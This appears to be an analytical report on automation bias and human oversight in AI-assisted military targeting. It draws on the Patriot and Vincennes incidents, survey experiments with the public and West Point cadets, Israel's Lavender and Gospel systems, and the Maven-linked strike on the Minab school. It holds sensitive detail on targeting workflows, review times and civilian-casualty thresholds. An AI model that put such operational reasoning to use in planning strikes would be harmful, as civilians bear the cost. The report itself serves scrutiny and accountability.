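In at least some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was not in its auto-fire mode, and the crew confirmed an engagement they could have refused. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita attribute this largely to the US Army's choices. Its guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, because a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time to decide. Training emphasised rote drills over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in it. They learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot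 for 35 years, concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

The Patriot system also failed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, point to faults in its automated tracking and in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by radio. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also blamed the displays, software and operating procedures. A better-trained crew might have caught the errors, but the Army had also chosen a default suited to ballistic missiles and used it where many allied aircraft were flying.

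The US Navy had a comparable air defence system, AEGIS, and taught its crews to rely more on people. Several qualified sailors helped identify each radar contact, even when the system was in an autonomous mode. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, a cruiser equipped with AEGIS, nevertheless mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard.

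*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the 1988 downing of an Iran Air airliner as a case of algorithm aversion, in which AEGIS correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official record supports only part of that account. In a review included in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the sensor data were accurate but that nobody had ever advertised AEGIS as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The crew therefore seem to have misread correct data rather than rejected a correct recommendation.

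One operator announced that the contact was an F-14 fighter after his equipment picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s used. He had set the equipment to the area around the airfield, and it stayed on that area as the airliner flew away, so the code may have come from another aircraft. A colleague then reported that the contact was descending, though it was climbing. Three others on watch believed the same, but Crowe couldn't establish whether they had reached that view independently. The captain decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. He had known of the possible threat for less than five minutes, and his ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time.

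Crowe doubted that the altitude error was decisive, and he thought the captain had acted reasonably. He wasn't a neutral judge, since he had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. But he also suggested a weakness in the system when he recommended a simple change, showing the crew directly whether a contact was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Navy planned to modify its displays and give AEGIS operators psychological tests.

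More human involvement might have saved the two aircraft over Iraq, but human involvement didn't save Flight 655. Four people on watch agreed that the airliner was descending, but their agreement was weak evidence if some of them were repeating what they had heard. A targeting cell could make the same mistake if three analysts read the same summary and the commander counts their views as three independent opinions.

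Patriot and AEGIS in those years followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could work out much of what the systems had done. Air defence crews also have less time to decide than staff in most other kinds of targeting. The two accidents are good evidence of how crews fail under pressure, but they can't show how often staff who use a machine learning model and have several minutes to decide would fail.

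### The aircraft identification experiments

Horowitz and Kahn asked members of the public to decide whether an aircraft was friendly, much the same problem those crews faced. They surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented the adult population, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

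The respondents learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten real rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds in each to identify a partly hidden aircraft. After they answered, those in eight of the nine conditions received advice from a supposed team member, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right. Respondents could then change their answers.

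In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Those with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. Respondents who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

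These figures measure reliance on advice rather than automation bias, because many of the switches were from a wrong answer to a right one. The average respondent also had good reason to listen to anyone who might know more, having got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5.

People were roughly two percentage points more likely to follow the AI when the researchers described it as extensively tested, although its advice was no more accurate. A force that relies on a vendor's description of its own testing could likewise come to trust a product more without the product being any better.

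The curve also suggests a problem with short training courses. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist and former officer Joseph Chapa called for more AI education across the armed forces and specialised training for targeting staff (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the curve holds for soldiers, a two-day course on a new system might take a novice to the point where people rely on AI most. But the rise was only five points, and the survey compared different people rather than following anyone through a course.

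### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment on US Army cadets at West Point. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a little course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The study measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to a wrong answer because the AI had recommended it. It used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide.

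| | Public (702) | Cadets (236) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of rounds in which it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

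Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The adjusted estimates account for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap (4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets, 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups looks doubtful. The paper treats the last row of the table as aversion and describes it as rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but the count seems to include rounds in which the two agreed. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in four of the nine conditions, so 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The paper counts 516, which leaves little room for having excluded the rounds with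 agreement. A cadet who gave the right answer, heard the AI confirm it and kept it would then count as averse, so much of the 44 per cent may be agreement.

The automation bias result is less vulnerable to this problem, because only people who first answered correctly could switch to a wrong answer. Cadets probably answered correctly more often at first, so they would have had more chances to be misled by wrong advice, yet they followed it less.

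Why they did so is harder to establish. The paper suggests that West Point's military and AI education helped, but acknowledges that it can't prove this. Cadets knew much more about AI than the public, but in the adjusted analysis, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. That analysis tested only for a straight-line relationship in 870 rounds, so it could easily have missed a curve like the one in the first study. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, when far more people had used AI chatbots.

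Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, whereas the description made little difference to the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It would be in a force that publishes honest test results, but in the experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. A cadet who takes such assurances seriously could be easier for a vendor to mislead.

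### From a survey to a targeting cell

In the cadet study, future officers deferred to machines less than civilians did. A common worry is that officers might defer more, since their work rewards speed and most have little technical training. The result is useful evidence against the idea that military culture inevitably produces automation bias.

The cadet survey is much weaker evidence about how a targeting cell would behave. The median cadet spent 12 minutes on it and risked nothing by being wrong. An analyst at the end of a night shift has seen hundreds of alerts, knows that soldiers may die if he rejects a real launcher, and may have a colonel pressing him to decide. The cadets could also check the aircraft in the easier rounds against a guide, while an analyst often can't see what is under camouflage netting.

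The AI in the experiment was also right only half the time, and respondents got no feedback after the practice rounds. Staff who use a real system for months may repeatedly see it proved right. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The experiment may therefore understate how much experienced users would defer. It also measured only errors of commission, so it provides no evidence about launchers that the software never flagged.

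Organisations can make staff defer to a system even when they are individually sceptical of it, and a survey of people working alone can't detect this effect. As the paper acknowledges, if standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the senior officers who wrote them are at fault. The Patriot crews worked under procedures close to these.

All the cadets attended an American academy. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population and recommend repeating the study with sergeants, mid-career officers and other services. The larger survey covered the public in several middle powers, including Australia, France, Japan and South Korea, but didn't examine their officers separately. Neither study can show how a Polish or Indian targeting cell would behave.

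A middle power could test fairly cheaply whether its own staff reject bad recommendations. In an exercise using its own software and footage, it could insert recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the staff reject. It would also have to count how many sound recommendations they reject, or it might reward people for rejecting everything. The exercise would test officers at their real desks and in their real chain of command, and the force wouldn't need the supplier's code to run it.

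### Illustration: three reviewers and a longer list

Suppose three people review recommendations during a 12-hour shift, with no breaks and one reviewer per recommendation. Together they have 36 hours, or 2,160 minutes. Suppose also that one recommendation in ten is wrong and the reviewers catch half of those.

| | 100 recommendations | 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 21.6 minutes | about 2.2 minutes |
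| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 5 | 50 |
| Errors that pass | 5 | 50 |

The table makes the longer list look better than it should, because it uses the same share of errors caught for a two-minute review as for a 21-minute one. In 21 minutes a reviewer can watch the drone video, telephone the unit that sent it and look at last week's images, but in two minutes he has time only to read the summary. If the extra time raised the share of errors caught on the short list from half to 80 per cent, only two would be missed, and the tenfold increase in recommendations would mean 25 times as many missed errors.

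The force would need 30 reviewers to give each of the 1,000 recommendations 21.6 minutes. The original three could get through 6,480 in a shift if they spent 20 seconds on each, the disputed figure reported for Israel's Lavender system.

Reviewers also reject some good recommendations. If they turned down 5 per cent of the 900 that were right, the force would lose 45 real targets. It would approve 855 right ones and 50 wrong ones, so about 5.5 per cent of the approved list would be wrong, compared with 10 per cent before review. A commander under attack might think the lower error rate doesn't justify losing 45 real targets, but the people living near the 50 wrong ones would disagree.

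A more accurate system would let fewer errors through, even if its reviewers became less attentive. Suppose only 1 per cent of the 1,000 recommendations in a shift are wrong. Because errors are now rare, the reviewers grow less attentive and catch only a fifth of them. They stop two errors and eight pass, far fewer than the 50 that passed before. The force is safer as long as the software stays accurate. If a bad update or new enemy camouflage returns accuracy to its old level, and the reviewers still catch only a fifth of the errors, 80 pass.

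A force with a fixed number of reviewers can spend more time on some recommendations than on others. If 100 of the 1,000 recommendations are near homes and get 15 minutes each, the other 900 get 44 seconds each. That may well be the best use of three reviewers, but only if the right 100 are chosen. If the targeting software also makes that choice, an error in its map of where people live could leave the most dangerous cases with only 44 seconds of review.

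Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned at the September hearing whether someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Oliverio. For example, a log of 1,000 approvals would not show whether each took two minutes or two seconds unless the software also recorded the time.

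### When the recommendation comes from an ally

The Cove gives the example of an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to act on an ally's recommendation, which has a confidence score of 0.94. The ally's intelligence staff, none of whom he has met, spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. His legal officer has 30 seconds to advise him. The commander asks whether they are applying the ally's standard or their own.

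An Australian operator answers to Australian law whatever standard a partner uses, and allies word their published standards differently. As The Cove quotes them, the American directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", Britain's directive on military AI for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. An older British policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement suited to the context.

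Read literally, these phrases require different things. The American wording concerns a person's judgement about using force, although the directive covers weapons, not decision support. A British officer could arguably exercise oversight by supervising the process without examining every target. The NATO wording comes closest to addressing who is accountable for the result, but a headquarters could name that person without giving them any real chance to refuse.

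The practical differences are probably smaller. All three texts depend on the word "appropriate", and none of the quoted phrases sets a minimum time, requires an independent source or specifies how many targets one person may review. The Cove argues that the three approaches share a legal basis in Additional Protocol I and customary law. This slightly oversimplifies, because the United States never joined the Protocol and only customary law binds it. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. Australia was not among them, and it hasn't adopted any of its allies' wordings in published doctrine.

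The law of command responsibility doesn't fit the Australian's position well. Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol oblige commanders to prevent and punish violations, mainly by people under their command, and neither the partner's analysts nor their model is under his. His more direct obligation is to do everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers would ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. That test is fair to him, but if he had no way to check a bad recommendation, it could also mean that he did nothing unlawful and that no one else answers to an Australian court.

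Legality is only part of the decision. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should (Summers 2026, *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*). A lawful strike may still anger a government whose help the coalition needs or a town whose residents have been supplying intelligence. A partner's software may rank a target highly for military reasons without accounting for Australia's relations with that government.

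In this example the commander has the authority to refuse, but he lacks time and has little independent information, and refusing may mean letting the target go. A commander from the country that supplied the model would have the same amount of time, but he could more easily find out who had built the case, how the model had performed and what his own government had approved. That difference supports the claim that receiving a system from abroad widens the audit and override gap. The support is limited because the example is imaginary and commanders who work inside one national force often know little about their own software too.

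### Procedures, and the seconds they take

The Cove proposes five procedures that Australian units could try before the next deployment. It doesn't report how long any of them takes, so the times below are assumptions.

In the simplest procedure, the operator states the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the data source aloud, and the commander repeats each item. This might take 15 seconds. Everyone in the room hears if the operator can't name the data source. But a confidence score of 0.94 may sound more reassuring than it should when spoken aloud. The US Air Force program that was right only about a quarter of the time stayed confident when it was wrong, so the operator should also state the model's accuracy in similar conditions, if anyone has measured it.

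Flagging doubtful data takes almost no time if staff or software attach the flag before the recommendation reaches the commander. In a coalition that relies on one partner's model, however, nearly every recommendation would carry the flag for partner data, and people soon stop noticing a warning they always see. A flag for a more specific concern, such as a model updated the day before, would stand out more.

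For riskier strikes, a second person would also have to approve. In the illustration with 1,000 recommendations, a second review that caught half of the 50 remaining errors would leave 25. To catch that many, the second reviewer would have to work from separate evidence and not simply trust the first, which the watch team on the Vincennes apparently failed to ensure. The procedure could take 30 seconds or much longer, depending on whether the second officer is in the room. The Cove proposes that each unit set a maximum delay in advance.

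The legal officer's script has five questions. The most useful is whether the force can identify the target as lawful from evidence independent of the AI. Others cover civilian harm, the origin of the data and the Australian rules of engagement. The last is what the lawyer would want to know with ten more seconds, which gives a junior officer an easy way to voice a doubt. But at ten seconds for each question and answer, the script takes 50 seconds, and the lawyer in the example has only 30.

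The spoken exchange, the second approval and the legal script would together take 95 seconds, not counting time to look at the target, and only 90 seconds are available. A unit that tried to do everything in that time would probably end up reciting the answers, the same kind of rote drill that critics blamed for the Patriot crews' failures.

Much of this work can be done before the last 90 seconds. The partner's staff had been watching the target for 16 hours, during which the Australians could have asked which model was in use, where its data came from, which legal standard applied and whether they had their own evidence. The final exchange could then cover only what might have changed, such as whether this is still the same vehicle and whether anyone has walked up to it. Summers similarly proposes that allied governments agree now on which judgements people must make, before they fully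 integrate these systems. Early preparation helps less with targets that appear without warning, which are often the ones for which commanders most want fast software.

Reviewing strikes afterward takes none of the commander's time, but it needs staff. At 30 minutes each, 50 reviews would take 25 hours, or about two extra people on 12-hour shifts. A review comes too late to save anyone in that strike, but it could reveal that one model fails at dusk or that one shift approves every recommendation, provided that somebody can establish what the target really was.

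A unit also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers in time. The Patriot guidance favoured firing, which makes sense if a missile is about to hit the battery. For a truck parked near houses, the default could be to hold fire, and the unit would accept that some real launchers will escape.

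## What the Gaza and Iran campaigns show

The best-documented uses of AI targeting are in Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the US-Israeli war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Most of the evidence comes from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. Neither the Israeli nor the US military has published its software's error rates, its review logs or a full investigation of how it chose its targets.

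### Gospel and Lavender

Gospel recommends buildings to attack, while Lavender reportedly scores people. In November 2023, the Israeli military described Gospel on its website as a way to produce targets quickly. It said an analyst makes a separate identification, which is compared with the machine's recommendation. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that a targeting machine used in May 2021 generated 100 targets a day, while staff had once produced 50 in a year. He said Israel attacked about half of the 100. Reviewers may have rejected many recommendations, or the air force may only have run short of time.

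The claims about Lavender come mainly from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'*. +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published it in April 2024 with the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant raised a person's score, as did changing phones or addresses often. Staff set a cut-off, and people above it became potential targets. Another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a man marked as a target went home, where the air force often bombed him along with his family.

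The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. It then let staff adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. In the first weeks, the army reportedly accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

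The 10 per cent error rate is uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people and 30 were misidentified, the true rate could plausibly be between 7 and 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 of the 37,000. The rate also depends on the cut-off, which the officers said changed as commanders pressed for more targets. People just below an old cut-off are more likely to be civilians than people far above it, so lowering the cut-off would raise the error rate above the one measured earlier.

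The definition of a militant also affects whether a check catches errors. One officer said the developers had trained Lavender partly on employees of Hamas's internal security ministry, whom he didn't regard as fighters. A model trained that way could flag a civil defence worker, and the flag would pass a check that used the same loose definition.

The short review time explains how a small staff could get through such a list. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names would take one person about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with 771 shifts at ten minutes each. The officers also said that, to save time, the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior militants. It therefore lost its best chance to learn whether the 10 per cent figure still held.

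The Israeli military rejected this account. It told The Guardian that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that a name in it did not authorize an attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. It also denied using AI to predict whether someone was a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, in which the head of AI at Israel's Unit 8200 described using machine learning to find unknown militants from known ones. The rules may have required independent checks, even if some officers spent 20 seconds on them. Finding out how long reviewers usually took would require the logs.

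### Command thresholds in Gaza

Later reporting gave more weight to commanders' orders. In December 2024 The New York Times published *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that an order issued within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths. In the new war, officers also frequently estimated the number of people in a building from phone use across the whole neighbourhood.

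The Israeli military acknowledged that it had changed its rules and said it had acted lawfully. The limit of 20 is among the better-supported facts about the campaign because documents and a much larger group of witnesses back up what Abraham's six officers had said, whereas Lavender's error rate has no comparable support.

A hypothetical example separates the effect of the software from the effect of the orders. Suppose software marks 100 people for attack, ten of them wrongly, and commanders allow up to 15 bystander deaths per strike. Up to 1,500 bystanders could then die within the rules, and the ten people marked by mistake bring the maximum to 1,510. Perfect software would prevent the ten mistaken strikes and lower the maximum to 1,350. Keeping the flawed software but allowing only five bystander deaths per strike would lower it to 510.

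On these assumptions, the commanders' limit matters far more than the model's accuracy. But the limit applies to each strike, and the software affects the number of strikes. If it supplies ten times as many names and the air force attacks them all, the overall ceiling rises tenfold under either limit. A permissive limit therefore does much less damage in a force that can find only 50 targets a year.

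*Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025) describes how Israeli officers used an AI audio tool to work out roughly where the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari was making his calls. The strike on 31 October 2023 killed him and, according to the monitoring group Airwars, more than 125 civilians. The tool had apparently helped find the right man, but a more exact location might have allowed a smaller strike.

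In another case a reviewer caught the error. Biesecker, Mednick and Burke (2025), in an Associated Press investigation of Israel's use of American AI models, interviewed an intelligence officer who found a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals" attached to several people's files. It was the only incriminating item in those files, but it listed at least 1,000 students taking exams. The officer had to open and understand the document to discover this, which takes longer than 20 seconds.

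In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17 per cent of the total. The Israeli military disputed the figures, and the list omits any fighters Israel never identified. Even if the ratio is roughly right, it can't be used to judge Lavender, because nobody outside the military knows which strikes began with a Lavender score.

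### Maven in the war with Iran

American forces used Maven to prepare targets for the war with Iran. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), by Bloomberg journalists in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account. More than 1,000 Iranian targets came under attack in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how well each served the operation's objectives. Maven combined more than 150 data inputs and let them do much of that work in several minutes. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report from March that Maven was generating targets as well as ranking them.

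A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but staff had drawn up many of them before the war, so that figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target. The pace also depended on ships, aircraft and missiles, and on the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming opening attack. The public record doesn't show how many of the 1,000 Maven proposed first, or how many were mistakes, though one was a primary school.

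### The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. According to Amnesty International (2026), the provincial governor put the time at 10:45, an hour after the air campaign began. Amnesty could not speak directly with witnesses or victims' families because the Iranian authorities had shut down the internet. Counts of the dead vary.

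| Source of the count | Deaths at the school |
|---|---|
| Bloomberg's investigation (Los Angeles Times) | More than 150, including at least 123 children |
| UN fact-finding mission (Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026)) | More than 150, including about 120 children |
| Iranian state media (Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026)) | 168, most of them children |
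| Iranian authorities, speaking to The New York Times (Human Rights Watch (2026)) | At least 175 |

These counts partly depend on one another. The mission's figures come from Iranian officials, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. But Human Rights Watch also matched some names on lists of the dead with details on body bags and coffins, so it did not rely only on an official total.

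The school building was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Human Rights Watch (2026) found in an earlier analysis of satellite images that a wall went up between the school and the rest of the compound between February and September 2016, and that the school gained its own entrance without a security post. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The New York Times, as cited by Human Rights Watch, reported that the American intelligence database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Central Command officers created the target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

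At least one American analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The old classification therefore remained for another seven years.

Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours of the attack that the United States was responsible. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found American forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). A fuller investigation began that month, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July, The Jerusalem Post cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

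Officials who took part in the full investigation said that by September it had been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told staff its release would wait until after the elections. The Pentagon had not published it by early December. Draft defence laws in both houses of Congress would require its disclosure. Yeni Şafak's *US Army major files whistleblower complaint over Iran strike that killed six* reports that Democrats plan wide investigations of the war when they take control of Congress in January.

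The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the attack on the school was indiscriminate and a war crime. In its view, the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission reached a similar conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day, though Central Command denies attacking that city.

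The mission's explanation differs from Bloomberg's in one respect. The mission says the Americans relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials who spoke to Bloomberg described an old classification that nobody corrected. Both could be true, since a report of a commander would seem more credible at a supposed Revolutionary Guard facility. But if that report was recent, correcting the old classification might not have been enough to stop the strike.

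Lawyers have also debated recklessness. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* explains that failing to take precautions isn't a war crime by itself but can be evidence of intent or recklessness. It argues that the failure at Minab was so obvious that it would not be easy to claim there was neither. AI complicates this reasoning, because an officer who honestly believed that Maven would catch an outdated entry might have been careless without knowing of a substantial risk. That defence would be weaker for any senior officers who knew that Maven made no such check and let the belief persist.

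### The part AI played

There is good evidence that Central Command used Maven and that the school was in the system as a military site. Officials involved in the investigation say that once the site was in Maven, it became a recommended target for the first day. They also say that some staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it's unclear why.

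The school's false classification as a military building came from the intelligence database and predated the war by years. There is no public evidence that an AI model made that classification, and The New Indian Express stresses that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The comparison is loose, because this error was in the target list before anyone launched a missile.

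If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission by treating the absence of a warning as evidence that the entry was sound, although Maven apparently had no function for issuing one. An exercise in which staff must reject bad recommendations might miss this kind of error unless some errors are planted in the underlying data.

Palantir says it isn't responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in that data, and that there is no evidence its software failed. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. One person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. This suggests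 that such checks were technically possible, at least by the time Palantir built them, and that neither the company nor the Pentagon had treated them as essential before the war.

It's also unclear whether a slower process would have saved the school. With several more hours, staff might have opened a recent satellite image, or they might have trusted the database as their predecessors had for years. No AI was involved in May 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Several databases still had the embassy at its old address. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target before the strike, but that his concern did not stop it.

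### Software and command policy

The Pentagon expanded its civilian protection work after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Specialists mapped where civilians lived and suggested ways to attack targets with less risk to them. Hegseth then cut those teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. The team didn't review the Minab site, partly because so few staff remained and partly because commanders decided not to involve them. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and officials couldn't say whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

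Allam (2026) interviewed more than a dozen current and former national security staff for *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*. They said the administration had also lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets. Officials told Allam that the abandoned programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year, but they were speaking about operations in general. A writer at Lawfare argues that investigators should examine whether Hegseth's cuts helped cause the attack on the school.

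The table sets out where the chain failed in each case, and how much outsiders could check.

| Link | Lavender in Gaza | The strike at Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Probably flawed; an officer said the training data mixed officials with fighters | Failed; the site's classification was years out of date |
| Model | Reportedly wrong about one time in ten | No public evidence of a model error |
| Threshold | Reportedly changed under pressure for more targets | No score is public |
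| Review | Reportedly as little as 20 seconds; Israel denies that analysts skipped checks | Failed; no reviewer caught the error |
| Command policy | Allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter; well documented | Rushed target lists and cuts to civilian protection staff |
| Outside audit | Possible for deaths and damage, but not for scores or logs | Possible for the building's history, but not for Maven's output |

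In both campaigns, the evidence for blaming command policy is stronger than the evidence for blaming the software. Israeli commanders chose how many bystanders could die, and American leaders chose the pace and dismissed the specialists. None of these decisions required AI. Critics of the software argue that it made them more dangerous, either by supplying enough targets to apply a permissive rule thousands of times or by making a hurried list look as though someone had checked it. The evidence for this is weaker because it depends on what the staff believed and what the software displayed.

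Outsiders could use commercial satellite images to show that the school was visibly a school, but they have no comparable evidence about the review. According to Oliverio, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told a congressional hearing that faster targeting makes it hard to establish whether meaningful human judgement took place before a strike. At the same hearing, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa warned that investigators may be unable to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. They may not need to do so for Minab, since the old database entry could explain much of what happened, but they would need to for a Lavender score.

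### The argument that AI can protect civilians

Militaries also killed civilians by mistake before AI targeting, as in Belgrade and Kabul, and when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. A tired analyst can forget to check the latest image, but software can compare every site on a list with new images every night. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), a report for the American research organisation CNA, proposes software that would warn of nearby civilians and of changes since planners estimated the risk to them. Such a tool, given recent images of Minab, might have detected the wall and the football pitch.

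The Israeli military has made a stronger claim, telling The Washington Post in 2024 that its AI tools had reduced collateral damage and made human decisions more accurate. It published no comparison to support this. A convincing test would compare strikes that used AI support with similar strikes that didn't, under the same limit on civilian deaths. Israel loosened its limits as it expanded its use of AI, so total deaths can't show whether the claim is true.

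Palantir's new checks are the most direct evidence that software can help, but the only public account of them comes from one unnamed person, who gave no numbers. A useful account would include how many targets Maven flagged, how many of those flags were right, and how many bad entries it missed. A checking tool can also encourage the habit that officials blamed at Minab, if staff assume that a target without a flag must be safe to strike.

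A force can use the time that targeting software saves to check its targets or to speed up its attacks. If software saved an hour of work on each of 1,000 targets, spending six minutes comparing each site with a recent image would use 100 of the 1,000 hours saved, and the force would still be far faster than before. American commanders instead seem to have used the time to attack more targets sooner.

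### Forces with fewer resources

Few middle powers could repeat the Gaza campaign. Lavender reportedly depended on years of surveillance of a small territory whose phone networks Israel could monitor, and most states have no comparable data on a foreign enemy. A government fighting an insurgency at home is an exception, because it can get call records from its own phone companies. It could use those records to build a simple scoring model, though with a poorer list of known militants to train it on than Israel had, and perhaps fewer engineers to check the results.

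Most states also lack the missiles to strike hundreds of targets in a day, which limits the harm and leaves more time for each decision. A small force loses that protection if it also has very few analysts.

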